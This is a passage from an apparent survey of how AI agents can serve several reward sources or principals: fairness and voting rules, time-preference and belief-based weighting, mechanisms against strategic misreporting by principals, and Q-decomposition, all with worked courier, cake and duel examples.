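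The agent also needs to remember what each person has already received. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. What it should buy this week depends on who got their favourite last week. The usual method of working backwards from future rewards fails here because the value of a future reward depends on what each person already has. Their version of Q-learning therefore keeps a running total of each person's rewards. In two simulated tasks, it got a higher expected Nash score than the best weighted sum and the best random mixture of policies that each served one person.

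Chouaki and colleagues go further and have a neural network predict the whole distribution of future return vectors, which they combine with the running total. This lets the agent score episodes, but the table of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of sources. With 50 levels per source, the table has 2,500 entries for two sources and 6.25 million for four.

A training method may not optimise the score its designers intended. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer wanted to maximise the Gini score of the average returns, but they note that their version of DQN maximises the average Gini score instead. Because the Gini rule penalises inequality, this average is a lower bound on the score they wanted.

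### Voting with volumes

If the sources' numbers aren't comparable, the designer can use only their rankings. Voting rules need to know how high each option ranks, which is a problem when there are infinitely many policies. Alamdari and colleagues solve it by measuring volume. Each policy is a point in the occupancy polytope $\mathcal{O}$, so the rank of a policy for source $i$ is the fraction of the polytope that does no better for that source:

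$$F_i(v) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{d \in \mathcal{O} : \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \le v\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

Here $v$ is the return that the policy earns for source $i$. Tripling Client 2's rewards triples every policy's return for that client, so each policy keeps its rank. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the ranks either, so this approach doesn't need a zero point.

For routes A to D, the polytope is a tetrahedron with one corner per route. A return of 5 beats about 70% of it, and C's return of 4 beats about 49%. The designer can now apply various rules from the theory of voting:

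- Max-quantile fairness makes the lowest rank as high as possible. The courier gets the even mix, which both clients rank above 70% of policies.
- Borda count adds up the ranks, and also gives the even mix here.
- Approval voting counts how many sources have the policy in, say, their top 10%. A client then needs a return of at least 6.5, so only one of the two can approve, and either client may win.
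- The proportional veto core lets any group block a share of the policies equal to its share of the voters. Each client can block half, which leaves the mixes that use A on about 41% to 59% of trips.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always ranks above at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the polytope for every source, however many sources there are. The proof uses the polytope's centre of mass, because any flat cut through it leaves at least that fraction of the volume on each side. The centre doesn't depend on the sources' rewards, so their algorithm searches for a better policy. It picks a rank, finds the return a policy needs to reach that rank for each source, and uses a linear program to check whether one policy can achieve all those returns. It then raises or lowers the rank depending on the result.

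The other rules are harder to compute. Finding the policy that the most sources rank first is NP-hard, even approximately. Approval voting is also NP-hard if each source approves less than the top eighth of policies. It is not known how hard Borda count is. Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer programs, which can be slow in the worst case but worked well in their experiments.

In those experiments, an inspector watched five warehouses, each of which could be normal, risky or in the middle of an incident, giving 243 states. The inspector could visit one warehouse at a time, and each agent cared about some of the warehouses. The table shows averages over ten randomly generated problems. A lower Gini index means more equal returns, and Nash welfare is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ agents' returns.

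| Rule | Gini index, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini index, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Leximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, top 20% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, top 10% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

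Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both settings. With ten agents, its Nash welfare was slightly below Borda's, but the difference was about as large as the uncertainty.

The poor results for the sum and leximin are less informative than they look. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each agent's penalties by a different random factor, applied these two rules to the raw returns, and then judged every policy on returns rescaled to between 0 and 1. This shows that the two rules are sensitive to scale, as the courier example already did. The experiments omit the obvious alternatives, leximin on rescaled returns and the Nash product.

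Each voting rule ran in under ten minutes. Estimating the ranks required sampling 500,000 random policies, which took up to two hours per problem on 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of agents, states or actions will need better algorithms, and they leave continuous and unknown environments to future work. They also expect that agents could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under almost any voting rule.

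Volumes have another weakness, which is that they depend on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose only A and B are available, so that max-quantile gives an even mix. If a parallel street gives the same returns as A and the designer lists it as a separate route, more of the polytope consists of policies that favour Client 1. The rule then sends the courier along A or its twin on 71% of trips, although nothing has changed for either client. (In terms of Arrow's theorem, the rule gives up independence.)

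Rankings also leave out how strongly each source prefers one policy to another, so the hospital's blood counts the same as the shop's stationery. Voting makes sense only if the sources are people. Hayes and colleagues object to papers that treat one person's objectives as separate voters, because the result may be a compromise that the person doesn't want. For example, giving reliability and comfort one vote each would be wrong for a commuter who cares far more about reliability.

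### Recent work on learning fair policies

Most of the courier's answers above came from a known table of returns. Recent work tries to learn fair policies when the agent has less information.

In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a policy using only a fixed set of recorded experience. Their method optimises the Nash product or maximin directly, so the designer doesn't have to search for weights that produce a fair result. They report better fairness than existing methods on several benchmarks. The method also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which makes it hard to find a fair policy unlike anything in the data.

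Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to produce a Gini policy for any weights the user picks, and report fairer results than earlier methods in three domains. They also argue that policies chosen by the Gini rule always maximise some weighted sum, so methods based on weighted sums can find them. This is true if the attainable set is convex, but it can fail if the designer forbids both random choices and memory. For example, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the Gini rule picks C, which no weighted sum selects. Their finding that both memory and random choices can make policies fairer is consistent with this.

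*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives bounds on the regret of learning to maximise the Nash product, where regret is the total score an agent loses while it is still learning. With $n$ sources and $H$ steps per episode, the lower bound grows in proportion to $n(H/2)^n$. For ten steps, going from two sources to six raises this factor from 50 to 93,750. Much of this growth comes from the scale of the product itself, which can be as large as $H^n$ if each reward is at most 1.

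The Nash product may also keep groups from feeling cheated. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a joint statement as a decision process in which each action adds a piece of text. It tests whether any group could do better with a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. For the courier, each client alone could claim half the trips and get 5, so C, which gives each of them 4, fails this test and the even mix passes. In a small simulation with 81 possible texts, the Nash policy passed however polarised the preferences were, while the policy with the highest total became much easier for a group to beat as polarisation grew. The paper proves the Nash result in general, so the simulation mainly shows how badly maximising the total can do.

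### A procedure for choosing

Hayes and colleagues recommend collecting what is known about the users' preferences, and deciding which kinds of policy are acceptable, before choosing an algorithm. For a choice among the rules above, this suggests the following order:

1. Write down any hard limits and impose them first. Decide whether each must hold on average or in every episode, because the second can cost much more.
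2. If one source clearly outranks the rest, use strict priority, but state how much of it you would give up for a large gain elsewhere.
3. If the remaining sources have known exchange rates, such as market prices, use a weighted sum.
4. If the units are comparable and the sources are people with equal claims, use the Gini rule, or leximin if only the worst-off person's return should count until it can rise no further.
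5. If the units aren't comparable but each person has a clear fallback, use the Nash product and measure returns from the fallback.
6. If you trust only the rankings, use max-quantile fairness or Borda count, and check that you haven't listed the same action twice.
7. If the sources are one person's objectives and that person can't state any weights, show them several policies from the front and let them choose.
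8. For any rule except a weighted sum, average the returns first if people will judge the policy over many runs. Score each episode first if one run settles the matter.
9. Change the units, the zero points and any weights by amounts you couldn't rule out, and apply the rule again. If the chosen policy moves a lot, find out more about whichever number moved it before deploying anything.

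## Reward sources that differ in time preference or in beliefs

A designer who uses a weighted sum normally fixes the weights at the start. This works if every source discounts the future at the same rate and assigns the same probabilities to what will happen. If the sources differ in either respect, keeping fixed weights on their current expected returns can make an agent abandon its own best plan, or choose a policy that is worse for every source than some other policy.

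### Work and play

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent with two objectives. Each day it either plays, which earns 0.5 from the play objective, or works, which earns 0.3 from the work objective. The discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, because the pleasure of play is mostly immediate and the benefits of work arrive later. Adding the two discounted returns with equal weights gives these totals:

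| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent's best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Playing today adds 0.5 to the total, and working today adds only 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow adds 0.25 and working tomorrow adds 0.27.

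But if the agent makes a new plan the next morning with the same equal weights, it again compares 0.5 with 0.3 and plays. It does this every day and ends up with 1.00, the lowest total in the table. Neither objective would cause this alone, since an agent with only one of them would never want to change its plan.

The best plan requires memory, because there is only one state and the right action depends on whether the agent has already played. Random choices can replace memory when one occupancy measure serves all the sources, but not here, because each source weights later days differently. An agent that plays with probability $q$ each day earns $q$ from play and $3(1-q)$ from work, so if it earns 0.5 from play, it earns only 1.5 from work, compared with 2.7 under the best plan.

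### Why fixed weights fail

Pitis proves that the problem isn't specific to this example. Suppose each source ranks plans by expected utility and never changes its mind about a plan just because time has passed. We would like the combined ranking to meet four conditions:

1. It also ranks plans by expected utility.
2. It is *dynamically consistent*: the agent prefers one continuation to another today exactly when it will prefer that continuation tomorrow.
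3. It satisfies Pareto indifference, so if every source is indifferent between two plans, the combined ranking is too.
4. It exists for any set of sources, and each source can affect it.

No combined ranking that ignores the past meets all four conditions if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The core of the proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, by which the first and third conditions make the total a weighted sum of the sources' values, with weights $w_i$. Suppose a change in tomorrow's plan raises source 1's value tomorrow by 1 and affects no other source. Tomorrow's total rises by $w_1$, and today's total rises by $w_1\gamma_1$ because source 1 discounts by $\gamma_1$. Dynamic consistency requires the total to have its own discount factor, $\gamma_\Sigma$, so today's total must also rise by $\gamma_\Sigma w_1$, and therefore $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_1$.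 The same argument for source 2 gives $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2$, which is impossible if the sources discount at different rates.

If all the sources have the same discount factor, the contradiction disappears and fixed weights work. Pitis mentions imposing one "objective" discount factor on all sources, but leaves open whether one exists.

### One extra number per source

Pitis's repair is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each source's weight by that source's discount factor:

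$$w_i \leftarrow \gamma_i\, w_i$$

In the example, both weights start at 1. After one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it planned to. The weight on play keeps shrinking relative to the weight on work, so the agent goes on working.

The agent's reward for playing depends on how much time has passed, so it is no longer a function of the original state and action alone. The agent can handle this without remembering its whole history by storing one number per source, the accumulated discount, as part of the state. The standard methods for a single reward then apply.

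The theorem doesn't determine the total's discount factor. A designer could use the highest individual factor, which is 0.9 here, or rescale the weights to add up to 1 after every step. The choice doesn't affect an agent that follows its original plan, because an opposite change in the weights cancels out any change in the total's discount factor.

### How long the first day should rule

The repair makes the agent stick to the plan that looked best on the first day. This is what a procrastinator needs, but it looks less attractive if other people have to live with the plan later. Economists call this a *first-period dictatorship* because the preferences at the start decide everything that follows.

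It also changes the balance between the sources. In the example, play's weight relative to work's is multiplied by 5/9 each day, and after ten days it is about 0.3% of work's. If the two sources were a married couple sharing a household robot, the more patient spouse would soon control it almost completely. The impatient spouse would have agreed to this at the start in exchange for getting more early on, but might regret it later.

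Pitis suggests two compromises. One is to reset the weights every $N$ steps, which makes the agent in the example play once every $N$ days. The other, *historical discounting*, mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones after every step:

$$w_i \leftarrow \eta\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}\,w_i + (1-\eta)\,w_i^{\text{new}}$$

Here $w_i^{\text{new}}$ is the weight that the current day would choose, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the past counts. The agent starts afresh every day and procrastinates if $\eta = 0$, and follows the first day's plan forever if $\eta = 1$. If the weights $w_i^{\text{new}}$ stay at 1 and $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$, any $\eta$ above 0.9 makes the agent play once and then always work. With $\gamma_\Sigma = 1$, $\eta$ has to be above about 0.91, so the total's discount factor now has some effect.

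The advantage of historical discounting is clearest when preferences change. In another of Pitis's examples, the agent's preference gradually shifts from playing right away to playing once every ten days. With $\eta = 1$, the agent plays on the first day and then works forever, although this no longer matches its preferences. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.98 makes it play once, work for 50 days, and then play every ten days. The first day's total falls only slightly, from 3.200 to 3.198.

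Some conflict between the days is unavoidable. Always working gives every day the same total, 3.00. Playing on the first day raises that day's total to 3.20 without lowering any later day's total, so always working is wasteful. Economists have shown that over an endless future, no rule can treat every generation equally and always avoid such waste.

### Betting on a cake

Fixed weights also fail when principals hold different beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagine a robot that will divide a cake between two principals, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

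If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy to an even split because each is 90% sure of getting the whole cake.

A robot with fixed weights on the principals' current expected utilities never makes this bet. Once it sees the cake, the colour no longer affects either principal's utility, so the robot has no reason to treat red and green cakes differently. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 there are ties, which the robot could break by colour, but Critch and Russell show that one of the principals still expects at most 20. Every such policy is therefore worse than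 the bet for at least one principal, and an even split is worse for both.

Their main theorem gives the correct rule. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights $w_j$, the agent always chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_j w_j\; P_j(o_1,\dots,o_t)\; \mathbb{E}_j\big[U_j \mid \text{history},\, a\big]$$

Here $P_j(o_1,\dots,o_t)$ is the probability of the agent's observations under principal $j$'s original beliefs, given the agent's actions. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_j$ also uses principal $j$'s own beliefs. The agent therefore judges each principal's interests by that principal's beliefs, and gives more weight to principals whose beliefs better predicted the observations.

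Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1, so after rescaling the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Decision after a red cake | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
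| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

With the new weights, Alice gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets it. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11, not just 1/2, leads to the same bet. The strength of the disagreement matters more. If each principal were only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and with equal starting weights the robot would split the cake.

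The proof treats the weights as if they were probabilities. It supposes that a coin decides whether Alice's or Bob's account of the world is true, and that the agent earns the utility of whichever person the coin selects. Maximising the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities is the same as maximising expected utility in this imaginary problem. A red cake is evidence that the coin selected Alice, and Bayes' rule raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9. But the starting weights may reflect bargaining power alone, so a weight of 0.9 doesn't mean that the agent thinks Alice is probably right.

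If the principals have the same beliefs, each observation multiplies all their weights by the same number. The ratios between the weights never change, so this is equivalent to using Harsanyi's fixed weights.

The corrections for patience and for beliefs have the same explanation. In both cases the weights on the returns as seen *from the start* stay fixed. What changes is how much a source's current expected return contributes to that original total. If the sources differ in both respects, the weight of source $i$ after $t$ steps is proportional to

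$$w_i\;\gamma_i^{\,t}\;P_i(o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

These weights can become very unequal. If Alice and Bob each keep their own original odds for every new cake, and the first three cakes are all red, Alice's weight becomes 729 times Bob's.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

One objection is that Alice and Bob want the bet only because at least one of them is mistaken. Whatever the colour, giving one person the whole cake produces a total utility of 30, while splitting it produces 40.

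In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In one example, the citizens of a small, poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin argues that an outside organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build the bridge, because a shared preference matters only through the reasons behind it, and here those reasons conflict.

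*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If both are that confident, both prefer the duel. The paper proposes that a group should have to respect unanimous indifference between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of their outcomes. It proves that, if the group maximises expected utility, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a linear combination of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of the individuals' probabilities.

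In the cake example, equal weights make the probability of red 50% under this method. The bet is then worth 15 to each principal, so the robot splits the cake. In the duel, each man's expected utility is −2, so the group prefers no duel.

The restriction also avoids an older impossibility result. If the individuals and the group all maximise expected utility, each with a single set of probabilities, then a group that always follows unanimous preferences runs into contradictions or has to adopt one person's beliefs or tastes. Critch and Russell's agent avoids this differently, because it has no single probability for a red cake and evaluates each person's utility using that person's own probabilities.

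One problem with averaging beliefs is that the result depends on whether we average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that the cake is red. If we average Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% and then update on the report, the probability of red is 80%. If Alice and Bob each update on the report and we then average, it is about 64%.

Averaging can also ignore what the individuals know. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball and estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each puts the probability at 10%, and the average is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out from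 these answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the restricted Pareto condition, which can require a group to go against what all its members would prefer if they pooled their information.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a weaker test that requires no averaging. It accepts a change only if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief that would make them all prefer it if they shared it. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would need to think the chance of red is above 2/3 and Bob would need to think it is below 1/3, so no shared belief would make both of them prefer the bet.

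The test still allows trades between people who disagree, as long as the disagreement isn't the reason for the trade. In one example, a computer scientist believes her start-up has a 90% chance of success, and an investor believes the chance is 30%. He puts up \$1 million in return for half of a possible \$10 million. Both would still have reason to make the deal if they agreed on any probability of success above one in six. The test also allows trades based on differences in taste, as when someone who prefers apples swaps fruit with someone who prefers bananas.

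Another proposal is to respect unanimity when people agree about what they want, even if they disagree about the facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on this "common-taste" principle. Earlier work showed that the principle still leads to a weighted sum of utilities. It doesn't cover the cake bet either, because Alice and Bob want opposite outcomes.

How much these objections matter depends on what the designer wants. Critch and Russell want to make a shared agent attractive enough that people, companies or countries will choose it over building their own, and they particularly worry about an arms race between nations. Whether the parties choose it depends on what each expects when it signs. A designer who wants the principals to do well, rather than just expect to do well, has good reason to refuse the bet. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say that the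 gentlemen's agreement shouldn't justify a duel, but they don't argue that the duel must not take place.

### When the agent knows more than the principals

Pitis raises a related objection to a follow-up paper by Desai, Critch and Russell, arguing that the bargain is wasteful if the agent has better information than the people it serves. Suppose the robot knows that half of all cakes are red. It then expects the bet to give each principal 15, but must still carry out the bet instead of splitting the cake. Pitis concludes that designers should try to bring the principals' beliefs together first.

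This is good advice when it works. If the robot can convince both principals that the chance is 50%, they will no longer want the bet, and fixed weights follow from the theorem. Critch and Russell assume that the principals already know each other's beliefs, have taken the disagreement into account, and still don't want to change their minds. Critch and Russell leave it to future work to help principals share what they know, perhaps by offering a higher weight in return for information.

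The hard case is when the robot's beliefs are more accurate than the principals' but the principals don't think so. The robot may serve them better by overriding their beliefs, but they may not agree to use a robot that does this.

### When the loser wants to leave

Critch and Russell acknowledge that the advantages of such contracts also depend on the principals upholding them after the bets are settled. Before the robot sees the cake, Bob expects 27. If the cake turns out to be red, he gets nothing, and he would do better if he could cancel the agreement and insist on half. Critch and Russell also point out that real principals usually remain part of the agent's environment, which their model leaves out.

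If either principal can force an even split after seeing the colour, the bet is worthless. If leaving gives the loser less than an even split would, the principals can keep part of the gain from betting. Suppose the loser could get 10 by leaving. After a red cake, the robot could toss a coin to decide whether to give Alice everything or split the cake evenly. Bob would expect 10 from the toss and Alice 25. Before seeing the cake, each would expect 23.5, which is still better than the 20 from an even split. But Bob also has to accept the result of the toss, and if he loses it, he gets nothing by staying and 10 by leaving.

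Similarly, the procrastinating agent would rather play again on the second day, so the plan works only if the agent can't discard the weights carried over from the first day.

### When principals misreport their rewards

Principals can mislead an agent that has to learn what they want by asking or watching them, just as a client can gain by exaggerating its rewards under the sum rule. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) therefore describes serving several parties as a problem of *mechanism design*, the study of rules that work even when participants act in their own interest. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting.

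Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations what they want, then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. When there is only one person, they share the robot's goal and so want to teach it well, but when there are several, each would like the robot to favour them.

For example, suppose a robot divides its time between rooms to match the average of two people's demonstrations. The first person spends 60% of their demonstration in the kitchen. The second wants the robot to spend 40% of its time there. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot spends 50% of its time in the kitchen. But if the second person spends only 20% of their demonstration there, the average falls to the 40% they wanted.

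Fickinger and colleagues found the same incentive in a simulated grid world, where a robot inferred a single reward function from two people's paths. The second person did best by taking an honest path when the two wanted similar things, but a misleading path worked better when they wanted different things. In a second paper that year with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a person can compute the best misleading path in polynomial time for a standard family of learning methods. Manipulation is therefore easy enough to be a practical concern.

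A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what any designer can do about this. If people may have any preferences, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules that either allow only two possible outcomes or let one person alone choose from a fixed set of options.

#### Making lies costly

The theorem assumes that a demonstration has no effect except through what the robot learns from it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues point out that real demonstrations are often useful work. Someone who cleans the wrong room to mislead a robot ends up with the wrong room clean. If a person gives this direct effect a weight of $\beta$ relative to the robot's later behaviour, they lose something by lying.

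Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. The first person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third options. If the first person votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to them on average. If they vote for the second option instead, it wins and they get 0.4. But if voters also receive the value of the option they vote for, with $\beta = 1$, lying loses the first person 0.1 from their own vote and gains them only 0.07 from the outcome. Across all possible preferences in this set-up, the share for which lying can be worthwhile falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

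A large enough $\beta$ removes the incentive to lie. For a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to $M$, lying loses at least $\beta$ and gains at most $M$, so honesty is best if $\beta$ is greater than $M$. The paper states the same bound for tasks with many steps, but over $T$ steps the gain can be as large as $TM$, so the argument needs $\beta$ to be above $TM$. In the paper's grid world, honesty became the best choice only when $\beta$ was above 100. People would have to care a hundred times more about the demonstration than about what the robot does afterwards, which is unlikely if the robot will be in use for years.

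Honest demonstrations may still reveal too little. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues therefore propose that the robot reward each person only for actions they haven't chosen before, so that people work through their options in order of preference.

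#### Feedback for language models

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), pooling people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives them a reason to lie about their preferences. Suppose three people rank the answers X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, X, Z. With two points for first place, one for second and none for last, X beats Y by 8 to 7. If the two who prefer Y pretend to rank X last, X falls to 6 and Y wins.

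Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest person can do far more damage than this. In the worst case, that person can make the trained policy almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including them, cares about.

They also prove that, with $k$ people, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value in the worst case. For example, ten people might each value their own favourite policy at 1, a common compromise at 0.99, and everyone else's favourite at 0. Letting one person decide is strategyproof, but it produces a total of 1, while the compromise would produce 9.9.

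One way to avoid this is to charge people for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share the cost of training one model. Without payments, a group that places some value on every answer, but not equal value, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Their solution extends a classic payment scheme in which each participant pays for the loss it causes the others.

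Suppose the courier can take routes A, B and F, which return monetary rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). If both clients are honest, the courier takes F. Without Client 1, Client 2 would get 10 instead of 6, so Client 1 pays the difference of 4 and keeps 2. If Client 1 claims that A is worth 30, the courier takes A. Client 1 then gets 10 but has to pay 10, so the lie doesn't help. The scheme works only if the participants can pay and the designer is happy to measure what they want in money. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

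#### Splitting the decision into parts

Other methods avoid payments by assuming that the decision consists of separate parts. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each person values each feature of an answer, and use the median for each feature. If three people's values are 2, 5 and 9, and the third person claims 100 instead of 9, the median stays at 5, but the average rises from about 5.3 to 35.7. They prove that the possible gain from lying shrinks as each person provides more comparisons, and that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. The proofs assume, among other things, that the policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This assumption fails if, for example, safer answers are necessarily less detailed.

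Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat a model's behaviour as a long list of choices between two options and let people vote on each one. Voting against your own preference on one choice can only make that choice worse for you, and doesn't affect the others. Voting is therefore strategyproof, and it gives everyone what they want when they all agree. But votes don't measure how strongly people prefer an option. If two people prefer one option by 1 each and a third prefers the other by 10, the majority wins even though the other option would give a higher total. Letting a randomly chosen person decide everything is also strategyproof, but has the weakness of the ten-person example. Nobody has yet explicitly described all the strategyproof rules in this setting.

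Some training processes may give people no reason to lie about their rewards. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly select a model's outputs for further training, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting its rewards, whatever the other reports. The result applies only to the long-run behaviour of that process, so it doesn't carry over to the methods above.

#### Misreporting patience and beliefs

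Principals could also lie about the quantities that make the weights change. With Pitis's repair, a principal whose discount factor is 0.9 but who claims 0.99 has about 117 times as much weight after 50 steps as if they had told the truth.

A principal can also gain by misreporting beliefs. Suppose Alice has secretly looked at the cake and knows it is red. If she still reports 90%, she is certain to get all of it, and Bob accepts a bet he would have refused if he had known what she saw. Critch and Russell's assumption that the principals know each other's beliefs rules this out, but a designer may not be able to check that it holds. The no-betting test is safer here because it uses only the principals' utilities, so it would reject the bet whatever beliefs they reported.

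## Training one agent on several rewards

After choosing a rule, the designer still has to train an agent to follow it. Most training methods use a weighted sum, but at different stages. The simplest method is to add the rewards and train on the total. Another is to have a separate learner for each source estimate the value of each action, and the agent then adds the estimates. With language models, the designer can also turn each reward into its own learning signal and combine the signals, or train a policy for each reward and combine the policies.

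These choices matter largely because training doesn't always find the best policy. One method can therefore produce a policy that scores higher than another's on every reward source. When that happens, the lower-scoring policy can't have been on the Pareto front, and the better one is closer to it. If a new policy scores higher on one source and lower on another, it may only be at a different point along the front, which the designer could perhaps have reached by changing a weight. Papers often call both kinds of change an improvement.

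### Adding action values

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed *Q-decomposition* in 2003. Each source has its own learner, which estimates the return $Q_i(s,a)$ that its source will get if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. An arbitrator adds the estimates and takes the action with the highest total:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

The main benefit is that each learner can ignore the parts of the world that don't affect its reward. In the rabbit world of Simpkins and Isbell, the rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, which makes 15,625 states. The food learner needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and the wolf learner needs only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each has 625 states to learn about.

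The method goes wrong if the learners wrongly predict what the agent will do next. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that, from the next step on, the agent will take the best action for the learner's own reward source. Suppose the courier can take route A or B, or wait at the depot and decide one step later, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Action | Estimate for Client 1 | Estimate for Client 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
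| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Client 1's learner calculates the value of waiting as if the courier will then take A, and Client 2's learner calculates it as if the courier will then take B. The courier therefore waits. The numbers are the same at the next step, so it waits forever and both clients get nothing. Adding route F doesn't help, because F scores only 12. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) call the cause an "illusion of control" in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

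The inflated total comes from the same gap that the sum test measures. If route E is available, there is no gap, and the courier takes E at once. In general, the error is harmless when one policy is best for every source, since an action that is best for all of them also has the highest total.

An algorithm called Sarsa fixes this by updating each estimate using the action the agent takes next, instead of the best action for that source. If the courier keeps waiting, each learner's estimate for waiting shrinks towards zero, because waiting leads only to more waiting. Once the total of these estimates falls below 10, the courier delivers.

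Simpkins and Isbell report that Russell and Zimdars showed this version converges to the best policy for the agent as a whole, provided the reward scales are comparable. This is because expected returns under one shared policy add up. (If a learner observes only part of the state, its estimates average over the rest, and the total is only approximate.) Q-decomposition is therefore a way to learn the policy that an equal-weight sum selects. It doesn't offer a new trade-off, and it is as sensitive to units as the sum is.

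Simpkins and Isbell avoid that sensitivity by training an arbitrator to choose which learner to obey in each state. The arbitrator did equally well whether the learners used Sarsa or Q-learning. The evidence is encouraging but not strong, because it consists of learning curves from one small world.

An arbitrator that follows one learner at a time can't choose a compromise like F. Gupta and colleagues instead use a separate overall reward to train an arbitrator that learns a weight for every learner in every state. It then takes the action with the highest weighted total. They report that it beat earlier modular methods on the rabbit world and a racetrack, and was robust to mismatched scales. On the Atari game Qbert, it matched a standard single network while learning from less experience.

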